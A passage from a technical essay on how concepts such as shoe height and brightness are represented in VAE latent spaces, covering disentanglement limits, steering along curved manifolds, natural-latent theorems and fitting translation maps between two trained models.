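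If we replace the illustration's code (z₁, z₂) with (z₁, z₁ + z₂), the height edit becomes (1, 1) and the brightness edit stays at (0, 1), so the angle between them falls from 90 degrees to 45. The readout vectors become (1, 0) for height and (0, 1) for brightness. Both edits have the same effects as before. But Gram-Schmidt now subtracts (0, 1) from (1, 1) and returns (1, 0), which makes the shoe taller without brightening it. The same procedure fails in the original coordinates, although the two models produce identical pictures.

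Gram-Schmidt's failure in 2022 is therefore poor evidence that the larger VAE cannot separate height from brightness, and success would have been equally poor evidence that it does.

### How far does a VAE fix its coordinates?

A plain autoencoder's loss depends only on the pictures, so training doesn't favor one set of coordinates over another. A VAE's penalty narrows the choice, because stretching or skewing the latent space would turn the round cloud of codes into an oval one and raise the penalty. Rotating the space would not raise it, because a round cloud looks the same from every side.

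*Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) proves that the idealised loss is the same after any rotation. It also finds that training an ordinary VAE favours some rotations, because of a shortcut in the VAE's design. The encoder adds noise to each dimension independently, so the cloud of noise around each code can be stretched only along the coordinate axes.

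Their example is a decoder that turns a code (x, y) into three pixels: 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. Noise in x adds more error than noise in y, because the expected squared error is 50σ_x² + 3σ_y², where 50 is 4² + 3² + 5² and 3 is 1² + 1² + 1². With the means held fixed, the penalty in effect fixes the product of σ_x and σ_y by limiting the total precision. The VAE minimizes the error by making x precise and leaving y noisy, which brings the error down to about 24.5 in suitable units. If we rotate the code by 45 degrees and adjust the decoder to match, the two new coordinates affect the pixels about equally. Making one more precise than the other then helps little, and the lowest possible error is about 52.4.

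In general, noise causes the least error when small moves along different coordinates change the picture in perpendicular ways, meaning that the lists of pixel changes from any two moves have a dot product of zero. Rolínek and colleagues measured how far trained decoders were from this ideal, with 0 being perfect. On FashionMNIST, an ordinary VAE scored 1.36, a plain autoencoder 1.87 and a random decoder 2.11. When they allowed the noise to be correlated between dimensions, the VAE's score rose to 2.02, which supports their explanation.

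So the VAE's coordinates are not arbitrary, but 1.36 is still far from 0. The coordinates also tend to follow the patterns that account for most of the pixel variation, and there is no reason for these to match height or brightness. A VAE with a heavier penalty, tested on simple shapes whose true factors are known, averaged only 0.33 out of 1 for matching one factor to one coordinate.

Even when moves along the axes have perpendicular effects, other perpendicular moves in the code may not. In the three-pixel decoder, the moves (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular in the code, but their effects on the pixels, (5, −2, 4) and (3, −4, 6), are only about 26 degrees apart because x contributes most of each effect.

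Measuring angles in the pictures instead removes the dependence on coordinates. In *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models*, Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) define the length of a path through latent space as the length of the path its decoded pictures trace out. They prove that lengths and angles measured this way agree between any two models that produce the same distribution of pictures if, among other conditions, neither decoder produces the same picture from two different codes. Ordinary distances between codes are guaranteed to agree only if the set of decoded pictures isn't curved.

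The idea was tested by training 30 models from different random starts and measuring the distances between the same 100 pairs of pictures in each. Distances measured through the decoder varied less from model to model than ordinary distances did, both for handwritten digits and for photographs of faces. The face model was a VAE that didn't have to satisfy the theorem's condition on decoders, so the method seems to help somewhat even where the theorem isn't guaranteed to apply.

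This still wouldn't have solved the group's problem. Suppose one move adds a row of bright pixels at the top of a shoe and another brightens all the pixels below. The moves are perpendicular because they change different pixels, but both increase the picture's total brightness. An angle between pictures depends on every pixel difference, while a concept such as brightness depends on one particular combination of them.

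### What pictures alone cannot settle

Researchers call a representation disentangled if each factor behind the data, such as height or brightness, has its own coordinate. For several years, many hoped that VAEs with suitable penalties would learn such representations without labels. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no method can guarantee disentanglement from the data alone.

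A simple case is enough to see why. Let height h and brightness b be independent, and let each follow the standard normal distribution. Now define two new variables:

u = (h + b)/√2

w = (h − b)/√2

u and w are also independent and standard normal. A decoder that receives u and w can recover h and b, then draw the same pictures as before with the same frequencies. But increasing u makes the shoe taller and brighter, while increasing w makes it taller and dimmer. However many unlabelled pictures we have, we can't tell from them whether the "true" factors are h and b or u and w.

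The theorem extends this beyond rotations and normal distributions. Any two or more independent continuous factors can be mixed in infinitely many ways so that every new variable depends on every old one and the overall distribution stays the same. A method can still succeed if its assumptions happen to suit the data, but we can't confirm from the data that they do.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. On average, the method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. They could not reliably identify the good models using quantities that don't need labels, such as the reconstruction error. Most of the penalties made the dimensions of the noisy codes less correlated, but the dimensions of their means, which people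 usually take as the representation, generally became more correlated as the penalty got stronger.

This result is a reason not to expect a separate coordinate for height in either of the 2022 models. It does not imply that height and brightness are inseparable, since the group had more than unlabelled pictures. They knew which picture showed the taller shoe and could have measured height in thousands of others, as in the earlier probing protocol.

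A small amount of extra information can help a lot. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained over 52,000 models on four datasets of simple images. With 100 labelled pictures, between 0.01% and 0.5% of the data, they could usually identify the well-disentangled models. Using the same labels during training worked better still. Sorting each factor's values into at most five groups, or replacing a tenth of the labels with random ones, did little harm.

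Pairs of pictures can replace labels. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) considered pairs that differ in only some of their factors, like two nearby frames of a video. They proved that, under certain conditions, any model that matches the distribution of such pairs must be disentangled, even if nobody knows which factors changed. The conditions include independent factors, unlimited data and a known number of changes per pair.

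Their practical method drops the last condition. For each pair, it compares the two codes one coordinate at a time, assumes that the coordinates that differ least didn't change, and replaces the two values of each of those coordinates with an average. The model can then record a difference between the pictures only in the remaining coordinates, which encourages it to use separate coordinates for each factor. The method reliably learned disentangled codes across more than 15,000 models on five datasets, including photographs of a robot arm.

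The white shoe and its taller copy are a pair of this kind, but the group used them only after training. If the VAE had been trained on many such pairs for height and for brightness, it might have learned a separate coordinate for each.

### When tall shoes are also bright

The impossibility theorem assumes that the factors are independent. When they are correlated, a mixed code can fit the data better than one that separates them. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of foot length and body height. People can imagine a tall person with small feet, but a model that sees few such people may store a single factor for size.

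A VAE can mix correlated factors because its penalty favours independent coordinates. If one coordinate stood for foot length and another for body height, sampling them independently would produce tall people with small feet more often than they occur in the data. Träuble and colleagues prove that when the factors are correlated, a model with independent coordinates can match the data perfectly only if its coordinates mix the factors.

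They tested this in a study of 4,260 models. In one dataset of simple three-dimensional scenes, they correlated object size with viewing angle. When the correlation was strongest, one coordinate typically followed the two factors as they changed together, and another recorded the smaller deviations from that trend. A score for how hard the two factors were to separate averaged 0.38, compared with about 0.09 for the other pairs of factors and 0.08 for the same pair without the correlation.

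If brighter shoes in FashionMNIST also tend to be taller, the same thing could have happened in the larger VAE. One coordinate would make a shoe taller and brighter, and a weaker one would make it taller and dimmer. The group behind the 2022 experiment didn't report measuring this correlation. The smaller VAE was trained on the same pictures, so correlation alone doesn't explain why the group noticed the side effect only in the larger one.

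A mixed code can sometimes be corrected. Träuble and colleagues used linear regression on 100 labelled pictures to predict the true factors from the two mixed coordinates. Replacing the coordinates with these predictions cut the score from 0.38 to 0.17. A model they examined closely could also reconstruct combinations of size and angle absent from its training data, and the codes for these combinations extended the existing pattern regularly. This is encouraging for the commenter's cancelling mixture, which may have to produce shoes that are rare in the data. Training on pairs of pictures often gave perfectly disentangled codes despite the correlation.

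*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) points out that labelling every picture doesn't help if the training method requires statistical independence, because two correlated factors cannot occupy independent parts of a code. The paper proposes a weaker requirement, that the parts be independent once the values of the correlated factors are known. For shoes, the part of the code for brightness could still carry some information about height, but no more than brightness itself does.

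### A direction may hold only nearby

So far the readout vectors in the illustration have been the same everywhere. Suppose instead that height is z₁ and brightness is ½z₁² + z₂. The readout vector for brightness is then (z₁, 1), which changes with the state. At z₁ = 1 it is (1, 1), and a small step along (1, −1) does not change brightness. At z₁ = 3 it is (3, 1), and the same step brightens the shoe at a rate of 2 units per unit of height. To hold brightness constant there, the step must be along (1, −3). A longer move at constant brightness must follow the curve z₂ = constant − ½z₁², so the direction has to be recalculated at every step.

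The 2022 group took a direction from one white shoe and applied it to an ordinary grey one, so they could easily have run into this problem. It might have been hard to see at first, because a white pixel can't get any brighter.

The states that a model normally produces can also lie on a curve. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, whose experiments the IPMU slides summarise, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked the language model Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the model's internal states for each answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages. The curve was a loop for days of the week, and open for ages and letters of the alphabet.

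They then compared distances between states with distances between the model's outputs, which are probabilities for the possible answers. For months, the correlation was 0.89 when they measured the distance between states along the curve and 0.53 when they measured it in a straight line. For ages, the correlations were 0.999 and 0.36. They also searched for changes to the internal state that would make the output pass smoothly through the values in between. The resulting paths followed the curve, although the search had targeted only the outputs.

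Age is as simple a quantity as shoe height, so a straight direction can misrepresent even a simple concept. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a model trained to predict the next image of a car in a valley. The model's states for different positions of the car formed a curve. Moving a state along this curve moved the car smoothly up and down the hill, but moving it in a straight line garbled the image at some points and made the car jump to a different place at others.

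How much this matters depends on how strongly the states curve. *Curveball Steering* (2026) tested this on artificial states in 512 dimensions, whose curvature the researchers could set. Their curved method did better than straight steering when the curvature was high, and its advantage grew as they increased the curvature. The artificial states lay on patches of a sphere, so the test supports the general idea but doesn't show how curved a real model's states are.

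Empty regions are probably less of a problem in a VAE, because its noise and penalty encourage the codes to fill the gaps between them. Syrota and colleagues compared a straight path with a curved one in their face VAE and saw no significant difference between the generated pictures. For shoe height, curvature seems more likely to cause trouble by making the readout vector change from shoe to shoe. One could check this by finding the cancelling mixture at several shoes and seeing whether it stays the same.

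### Sliders in image generators

Much larger image generators still have the same problem. Many tools now offer sliders for gradually changing one attribute of a picture, such as a person's age. *SliderEdit* (2025) notes that many earlier slider methods also change other attributes, or get worse when a user combines several edits.

*CompSlider* (2025) blames the problem on attributes that often occur together in the training data, much as Träuble and colleagues found for VAEs. It proposes also training the part of the system that handles the sliders on random combinations of slider values. These combinations have no real pictures to compare the results with, so the training relies on other losses to keep the attributes apart. For shoes, this would mean asking for tall dim shoes and low bright ones as often as the common combinations.

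Another approach is to find a better set of directions. *All-in-One Slider for Attribute Manipulation in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses one sparse autoencoder to provide directions for many attributes, instead of training a separate slider for each. It did better than two separate-slider methods when users changed several attributes together. This is some evidence that sparse features can help with editing, even though ordinary probes are usually better at detecting a concept.

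*SliderEdit++* (2026) comes closest to the Gram-Schmidt idea, but applies it to the way sliders change the model's velocity. The system builds a picture in steps, and the velocity the model computes at each step determines how the unfinished picture changes next. Training penalises any overlap between the changes two different sliders make to this velocity, measured by the absolute cosine of the angle between those changes.

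This avoids one mistake in the illustration, where the two edits were perpendicular in the code but both changed brightness. It now matters whether their effects are perpendicular. But perpendicular effects can still share a side effect, as when a new row of bright pixels and brighter pixels below it both increase the overall brightness. The penalty could also discourage necessary overlap, since stretching the shaft of a boot and brightening it both have to change some of the same pixels.

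## When is it guaranteed that one model's concept can be found in another?

The 2022 group found shoe height separately in each VAE by encoding the same pair of pictures with both. *Translating between Latent Spaces* used its toy world of ten cells to show how a concept could be translated from one model to another. That world is small enough that the group could write down both models in full.

### Two models of ten cells

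The red circle moves one cell to the right at each time step and returns to the leftmost cell after reaching the end. The two blue circles sit side by side and move together, one cell per step, and both reverse when either reaches an edge. A cell that holds both colours shows only blue, so the red circle is sometimes hidden. A single frame doesn't show which way the blue circles are moving, so an observation has to be a sequence of frames.

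Both models are Bayes nets, which are diagrams of variables joined by arrows. Each variable's probabilities depend only on the variables whose arrows point at it. Multiplying those probabilities together gives the probability of any complete history.

The object model tracks blue's location, red's location and blue's velocity, which is 1 for right and −1 for left. The cell model gives each cell one of six codes:

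| | No blue | Blue moving left | Blue moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No red | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Red | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Suppose the cells are numbered from 0 to 9, red is in cell 2, and the blue circles are in cells 4 and 5, moving right. If we record blue's location by its left-hand circle, the object model's state is (4, 2, 1). The cell model's state is (0, 0, 1, 0, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0).

As before, the object model's identifier for blue's velocity, f₁, returns the third number, while the cell model's, f₂, checks the row for a 4 or 5 or for a 2 or 3. Getting f₂ doesn't require understanding the cell model's codes. The group's method is to generate sequences of frames with the object model, find the cell model's state for each, and label that state with the velocity f₁ reads from the object model. In the example, the ten numbers above get the label 1. A decision tree or a neural network can then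 learn f₂ from the labelled states. The group calls this learning step transferring the concept.

The learner's data covers only a tiny part of the cell model's latent space. Ten cells with six codes each allow about 60 million states, but at most 180 can occur, because the blue pair has 9 positions and 2 directions and the red circle has 10 positions. The identifier's output on the other states doesn't affect reading the concept, but it matters for interventions. For example, changing one of the two 4s to a 2 gives a state in which the blue circles move in opposite directions. That never happens in this world, so f₂ has no sensible output for it. The group notes that transferring control over a concept would also require searching for changes to one model's state that match the other model's predictions when the concept changes.

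### The complete-data formula

The recipe has a limiting case in which we can compare the models on every possible observation. Let l₁ and l₂ be the encoders, which turn an observation o into each model's state, and let c₁ be an identifier for the first model. We want an identifier c₂ for the second model that always gives the same answer:

c₂(l₂(o)) = c₁(l₁(o)) for every o

If l₂ is invertible, meaning that no two observations share a state, the solution is

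c₂(z) = c₁(l₁(l₂⁻¹(z)))

The formula recovers the observation from the state z, encodes it with the first model, and uses c₁ to read off the concept. It works for any concept that c₁ identifies, so it has the same weakness as any argument that relies on a lossless encoder, which has an identifier for every concept.

The group calls invertibility a strong assumption because it means the second model never loses information. They think it is reasonable for a perfectly modelled deterministic world, such as the ten cells, but it is much less reasonable for photographs of shoes that a VAE has compressed into five useful dimensions.

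### Models that discard detail

The write-up leaves open what happens when l₂ isn't invertible, as when one transfers a concept from a better model to a worse one. Whether an identifier exists in that case has a short answer. It exists exactly when the second model never merges two observations that differ in the concept:

if l₂(o) = l₂(o′), then c₁(l₁(o)) = c₁(l₁(o′))

A function c₂(z) can return the concept's value exactly when, for every state z, all the observations that share that state also share a value of the concept. Otherwise, c₂ would have to return two different values for some state, which a function can't do.

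Here are two models of the ten cells that are worse than the object model. One stores only the blue circle's location and velocity. The other stores the locations of the blue and red circles in the latest frame, but not in earlier ones.

| Observation (blue in cells 4 and 5) | Blue's velocity | State in the model without red | State in the latest-frame model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue moving right, red in cell 0 | 1 | (4, 1) | (4, 0) |
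| Blue moving right, red in cell 8 | 1 | (4, 1) | (4, 8) |
| Blue moving left, red in cell 0 | −1 | (4, −1) | (4, 0) |
| Blue moving left, red in cell 8 | −1 | (4, −1) | (4, 8) |

Neither model is invertible. The model without red merges the first two observations, but blue moves right in both, so velocity still has an identifier. The latest-frame model merges the first and third observations, where the velocities differ, so no learner can produce an identifier for velocity from that model, however powerful the learner is or however much data it has. Red's location has an identifier in the latest-frame model but not in the model without red.

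So a model that discards detail can still support transfer, but each concept has to be checked separately. This also means that size alone doesn't guarantee transfer. A concept is sure to transfer to a larger model if that model keeps every distinction the smaller one makes, but a larger model might keep different distinctions instead.

When the condition fails, the best available identifier returns the most common value for each state. If the four observations above are equally frequent, this identifier is correct half the time in the latest-frame model, which is no better than guessing. If blue moved right 90% of the time regardless of the frame, the identifier would be correct 90% of the time by always answering "right".

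For a VAE, the condition is informative only when applied to the noisy codes. The means for two different pictures are almost never exactly equal, so on any finite set of pictures nearly every concept satisfies the condition. But the same noisy code could have come from a tall shoe or a slightly lower one. No exact identifier exists in that case, so we have to measure how often shoes that share a code differ in height, and by how much.

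### A guarantee without seeing the other model

The complete-data formula requires both encoders. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) have the more ambitious goal of finding a property of one model's variable that guarantees it can be found in any other model that makes the same predictions. It isn't obvious that such a property exists, because two models can agree on everything testable and still have radically different internal structures, a problem for which they cite the philosopher Quine.

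Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same data, which they divide into two parts, X₁ and X₂. Each model also has a latent variable Λ, which the data do not show directly. The theorem uses three conditions:

- **Agreement:** Alice's and Bob's models give every combination of X₁ and X₂ the same probability.
- **Mediation:** once we know Λ, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂. For example, early rolls of a loaded die help to predict later ones only by revealing its bias, so the bias mediates between them.
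- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone. The colour of a bicycle is redundant in this sense if any small patch of its picture shows the colour.

A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. We can measure it very precisely from any moderately large chunk of the gas, and two chunks that are far enough apart have almost nothing else in common.

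Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the data and each one's latent mediates. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can then guarantee her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his model is, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The "if" part has a short proof in the exact case. By redundancy, Alice's latent equals some function f₁(X₁) and also some function f₂(X₂). Because Bob's model makes the same predictions, these two functions always match under his model too. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, and therefore so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). But two independent variables that always match can't vary. If each could be red or blue, one would sometimes be red while the other was blue. So Alice's latent has only one possible value for each value of Bob's, which means it is a function of Bob's. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*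 describes the same idea as a mediator having essentially all the information that the two parts of the data share.

The "only if" part holds because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. X₁ mediates trivially, because once it is known, X₂ can give no further information about it. If Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob might use, it must therefore be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂, which is the redundancy condition. The theorem has to assume that Alice's latent mediates, since otherwise a constant would satisfy the guarantee while carrying no information.

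If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, so they contain the same information in different forms. The proof of the "if" part never uses mediation on Alice's side, so it shows something slightly stronger than the theorem: a concept that is redundant across the data is a function of any latent that mediates, even if the concept explains only a little of what the parts have in common.

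### Small errors and a thousand coin flips

Real data rarely satisfy these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. They measure the redundancy error for X₁ by the conditional entropy H(Λ | X₁), the number of bits of uncertainty about Λ that remain after we see X₁. The mediation error is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once we know Λ. The uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's is at most the mediation error of Bob's latent plus the two redundancy errors of Alice's, one for X₁ and one for X₂.

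In the worked example, Carol flips a coin whose unknown bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which for a coin is the side that came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually has the same median.

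The first batch determines its own median, so that error is zero. Given only the second batch, an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median remains. A rough calculation gives a similar number. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is uncertain only when the bias is between about 0.47 and 0.53. That happens 6% of the time, and the uncertainty is then at most one bit.

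Applying the larger error to both batches gives a bound of 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, while keeping the two errors separate gives 0.058 bits. Someone who knows the coin's true bias can therefore nearly always say what Carol's median was. But the median is not itself a natural latent, because batches with 510 and 900 heads have the same median and lead to very different predictions for the next batch.

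### Brightness, height and the two halves of a shoe

Suppose we cut each picture of a shoe down the middle, into a toe half and a heel half. Both halves show how bright the shoe is. The height of a boot is visible only in the heel half, where the shaft is, although the toe may give some hint of the type of shoe. To put invented numbers on this, sort brightness and height into four equally common levels each, so that there are 2 bits of uncertainty about either one at the start:

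| Part of the picture | Uncertainty left about brightness | Uncertainty left about height |
|---|---|---|
| Toe half | 0.3 bits | 1.3 bits |
| Heel half | 0.3 bits | 0.2 bits |

If another model agrees on the data and its code mediates exactly, then by the theorem the code leaves at most 0.6 of the 2 bits about brightness undetermined. For height the bound is 1.5 of the 2 bits, which is a very weak guarantee.

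Brightness doesn't explain everything the two halves have in common, since they also come from the same type of shoe, but it doesn't have to. Only the other model's code has to mediate between the halves. Standard VAEs meet this condition by design. Their loss adds up a separate error for each pixel, which amounts to treating the pixels as independent given the code, so under the model's own distribution the code mediates between any two sets of pixels.

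Height can still transfer, even though the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The 2022 group found a height direction in both of its VAEs. The theorem covers every model Bob might choose, including one that nobody would train on purpose, whose latent is just the toe half of the picture. Autoencoders are trained to reproduce the whole shoe, which encourages them to encode height, and the theorem doesn't account for this.

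Whether the guarantee applies to a concept also depends on how we split the image. If X₁ is the odd-numbered columns of pixels and X₂ the even-numbered ones, both parts show the whole outline of the shoe, so height becomes nearly redundant. Two VAEs that made exactly the same predictions would then have to agree closely about height. Fine stitching that appears in only one column still wouldn't be redundant.

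Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob can agree on how to divide the data, and the choice also affects the size of the errors. In their example of 1,000 rolls of a loaded die, treating every roll as a separate part gives a poor bound on the error, because the bound grows with the number of parts. Using two parts, the first 500 rolls and the last 500, should give a much better bound. For shoes, alternate columns seem a fair choice, but it would be better to settle on the division before seeing which concepts it favours.

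### Maps that return probabilities

When no exact function exists, a map between models can still return probabilities. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) proposes such maps for an artificial agent that replaces its model of the world with a better one. The agent's programmers defined its goal in terms of the old model, so it needs a way to express that goal in terms of the new model's states.

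De Blanc's map φ takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over the old model's states, and a second map goes back. With a good pair of maps, we should be able to use either model in place of the other to predict the result of an action. For example, we could translate a state of the new model into the old one, predict the result there, and translate it back. Both models should also predict similar sensor readings. De Blanc measured the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and used a hill-climbing program to reduce it.

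He tested the method on an agent whose model of a corridor has four cells and is then corrected to five. The agent can move left or right, and it can detect whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. The method matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second cell with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It matched the new middle cell with the old second and third cells, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The agent's goal was to stand at the right end, and it stayed the same when translated into the new model.

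The map φ plays the same role as l₁(l₂⁻¹(z)) in the complete-data formula, except that φ may spread probability over several states. If the old identifier returned the cell's number, the translated one would return about 2.5 on average for the middle cell. De Blanc's method also doesn't need observations that both models have encoded, because it matches states by how they change and the observations they produce.

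However, the method gives no guarantee. The program got stuck in several different solutions, and the result above is the best of ten runs. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't computationally tractable for large models. There would also be less information for matching a pair of shoe autoencoders, because they have no actions and their states can be matched only by the pictures they produce.

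### Nearly equal predictions are not enough

Two trained networks will never make exactly the same predictions. The 2024 essay *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows how much trouble a small difference can cause for the theorem.

A channel takes in a million random bits and puts out a million bits. It either works and copies the input perfectly, or is broken and puts out unrelated noise. Alice gives a probability of only 2⁻⁵⁰ to the channel being broken, and Bob gives the same probability to it working. The divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits in either direction, which is tiny compared with a million.

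Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit input. Bob's is empty, because he thinks the input and output have nothing in common. Each latent meets its conditions to within about a billionth of a bit, but Alice's has a million bits of information about the channel and Bob's has none. Close predictions, as measured by this divergence, therefore don't guarantee close natural latents.

Readers raised several objections, some of which seem right to me. One argued that the behaviour may be desirable, since a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can reasonably change how a scientist divides up a whole subject. Another pointed out that Alice and Bob live in very different worlds despite the small divergence, and that two models trained on slightly different data probably don't differ in this way. People with two incompatible hypotheses also tend to keep a separate set of concepts for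 each, rather than deriving one set from the mixture.

The essay considers using a different measure of closeness, or requiring a particular kind of latent that survives updates better. An addition from July 2024 proves a bound for one such latent, built by resampling each part of the data given the rest. The essay calls the bound mediocre because it grows with the number of variables. The channel example is probably too extreme to worry about for two VAEs trained on the same shoes, but it means that similar reconstruction errors can't replace the agreement condition.

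### Noise and the price of a shared concept

A little noise in the data causes a different problem. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) gives an example in which Alice sees a fair coin flip. Bob sees the same flip, except that 1% of the time he sees an unrelated flip instead. Their views still share 0.955 bits of information. But every combination of views can now occur, so a function of Alice's view and a function of Bob's view are certain to agree only if both are the same constant. The noise therefore reduces the largest shared variable that exact redundancy allows from 1 bit to 0 bits.

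By contrast, a variable that explains the connection between the two views usually has to contain more information than they share. If Bob's view is wrong 10% of the time, the two views share 0.531 bits, but the simplest variable that mediates exactly between them needs 0.873. Information theorists have studied both quantities since the 1970s. An exact natural latent exists only when they are equal. Almost any noise makes them differ, so useful results depend on how small the errors can be at the same time.

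*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) answers this for two views that follow a joint normal distribution. It measures redundancy by a remainder, the information about Λ that the other view would add to one's own, and finds that for any two views and any latent

r₁ + r₂ = [I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂)] + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ)

where r₁ and r₂ are the remainders and I stands for mutual information. The bracket is whatever the latent tells us beyond what the views share, and the last term is the mediation error.

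For normal views with correlation ρ, the best latent with no mediation error leaves a remainder of ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits per view. At ρ = 0.9 the remainder is 0.46 bits, compared with the 1.20 bits the views share. It rises towards half a bit as the views become more alike, and falls to zero only when they are identical. Allowing some mediation error can make the remainder much smaller. At ρ = 0.9, a latent that leaves 0.18 bits of the connection between the views unexplained can have a remainder of only 0.18 bits.

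The bias of a loaded die shows the same half-bit remainder. If Alice and Bob each see a long run of rolls of equal length, adding Bob's run to Alice's doubles her data and halves the variance of her estimate. This gives her half a bit more information about the bias, however many rolls she already has. Wentworth and Lorell's claim that the bias is approximately natural still holds, because half a bit is a smaller share of the total information as the runs get longer, but the error doesn't go to zero.

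When there are several features, the *Introduction* to this series of essays says that the best shared latent keeps those on which the views overlap strongly and completely drops those on which they overlap weakly. If this were also true of the two halves of a shoe, the latent might keep brightness and lose height entirely, rather than represent height vaguely. But the *Introduction* also says that the world isn't even approximately normal in this sense, so this is more a suggestion for an experiment than a prediction.

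The remainder allows the latent to be random even when we know all the data, whereas Wentworth and Lorell's theorem requires each part of the data to determine it on its own. A comment on *Stochastic natural latent implies deterministic natural* gives the example of a temperature that determines both whether a mirror fogs up and whether a person has goose pimples. We can't tell the exact temperature from either sign. But if both change at about the same temperature, we can tell from either one whether the temperature is above or below that point, and this coarser variable can replace the exact temperature.

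In 2025, the essay gave a general proof that such a replacement always exists with a comparable error, but one step turned out to be invalid. *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* gave a new proof in August 2026, which bounds the sum of the errors rather than each error separately. A reader's comment explains that the sum matters because a random latent can be a coin toss between two deterministic ones, which allows trade-offs between the errors that no single deterministic latent can match. The result is useful in practice because random natural latents are easier to look for in a dataset.

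### A function can exist and be hard to learn

None of these theorems limits how complicated the translating function can be. Wentworth and Lorell say that natural latents make translation possible in principle, but that the agents must still work out which words refer to which latents.

The ten cells show how large the gap can be. A learner that considers only which codes appear anywhere in the row could learn f₂ from two well-chosen examples. In one, the red circle overlaps a blue pair moving right, so the row has a 4 and a 5. In the other, it overlaps a pair moving left, so the row has a 2 and a 3. If we instead replace the cell model's states with the numbers 1 to 180 in random order, no information is lost, and the complete-data formula still gives a perfect identifier. But each example now reveals the answer for only one state, so after seeing half of the states, the learner would be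 right about those and could only guess the rest, for an accuracy of about 75%.

The 2022 group expected the number of examples to depend on how similar the two models' abstractions are, and listed this as a question for further research.

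## How is a concept matched between two trained models?

A researcher who has found shoe height in one VAE can usually encode the same pictures with a second VAE. Each picture then gives a pair of states, one from each model, and most matching methods start from these pairs. The researcher can relearn the identifier in the second model, or fit a map between the two latent spaces and use it to transfer the concept.

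### Relearning the identifier

Relearning is the method used in the toy world of ten cells. The first model's identifier labels each picture with a height, and a new probe learns to predict those labels from the second model's states. The two models can have different architectures and numbers of dimensions, because the probe uses only the second model's states and the labels.

The labels include the first identifier's mistakes. If it outputs 15 pixels for a sandal 12 pixels tall, the new probe will learn to output 15 too. Relearning is therefore most useful when the first model is the only source of labels, such as when somebody has found an interesting feature in a sparse autoencoder. The earlier warnings about probes all apply, and each new concept requires a new fit.

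### Fitting a translation map

One translation map can serve for many concepts. Let x be a picture's state in the first model and y its state in the second. The usual choice is y ≈ Ax + b, where A is a matrix and b is a constant offset. Subtracting each model's average state from all its states removes the offset. The states then become the rows of two tables, X and Y, and least squares finds the A with the smallest total squared error:

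A = YᵀX (XᵀX)⁻¹

Ridge regression adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared entries of A, which changes the solution to

A = YᵀX (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹

The penalty matters for VAEs because the means of an unused dimension hardly vary. Without it, least squares may give these tiny differences very large weights and so fit noise in the sample.

The Procrustes map may only rotate or reflect, so AᵀA = I. *Physically Organized Latent Spaces in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (2026), which compares autoencoders trained on aerodynamic data, gives the standard solution. It uses the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a rotation or reflection, a stretch along the axes, and another rotation or reflection. If YᵀX = PSQᵀ, where S is the stretch, the Procrustes map is

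A = PQᵀ

Here is a fit on three pictures, with invented states from which we have already subtracted the averages:

| Picture | First model | Second model | Procrustes translation | Least-squares translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot | (2, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, 2) | (0, 3) |
| Sneaker | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1.5) | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1.5) |
| Sandal | (−1, −1) | (1, −1.5) | (1, −1) | (1, −1.5) |

YᵀX has the rows (0, −2) and (9, 0). Its stretches are 9 and 2, and replacing both with 1 gives the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which is a quarter turn anticlockwise. The total squared error is 1.5. The aerodynamics paper measures fit by dividing the length of the error by the length of the target, so a perfect fit scores 0. Here the result is √(1.5/15.5), or about 0.31.

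XᵀX has the rows (6, 0) and (0, 2), so the least-squares map has the rows (0, −1) and (1.5, 0). This map makes the same quarter turn but also stretches one axis, and it fits all three pictures exactly. Ridge regression with λ = 1 gives the rows (0, −0.67) and (1.29, 0). It shrinks the −1 more than the 1.5 because the first model's states vary less along their second dimension.

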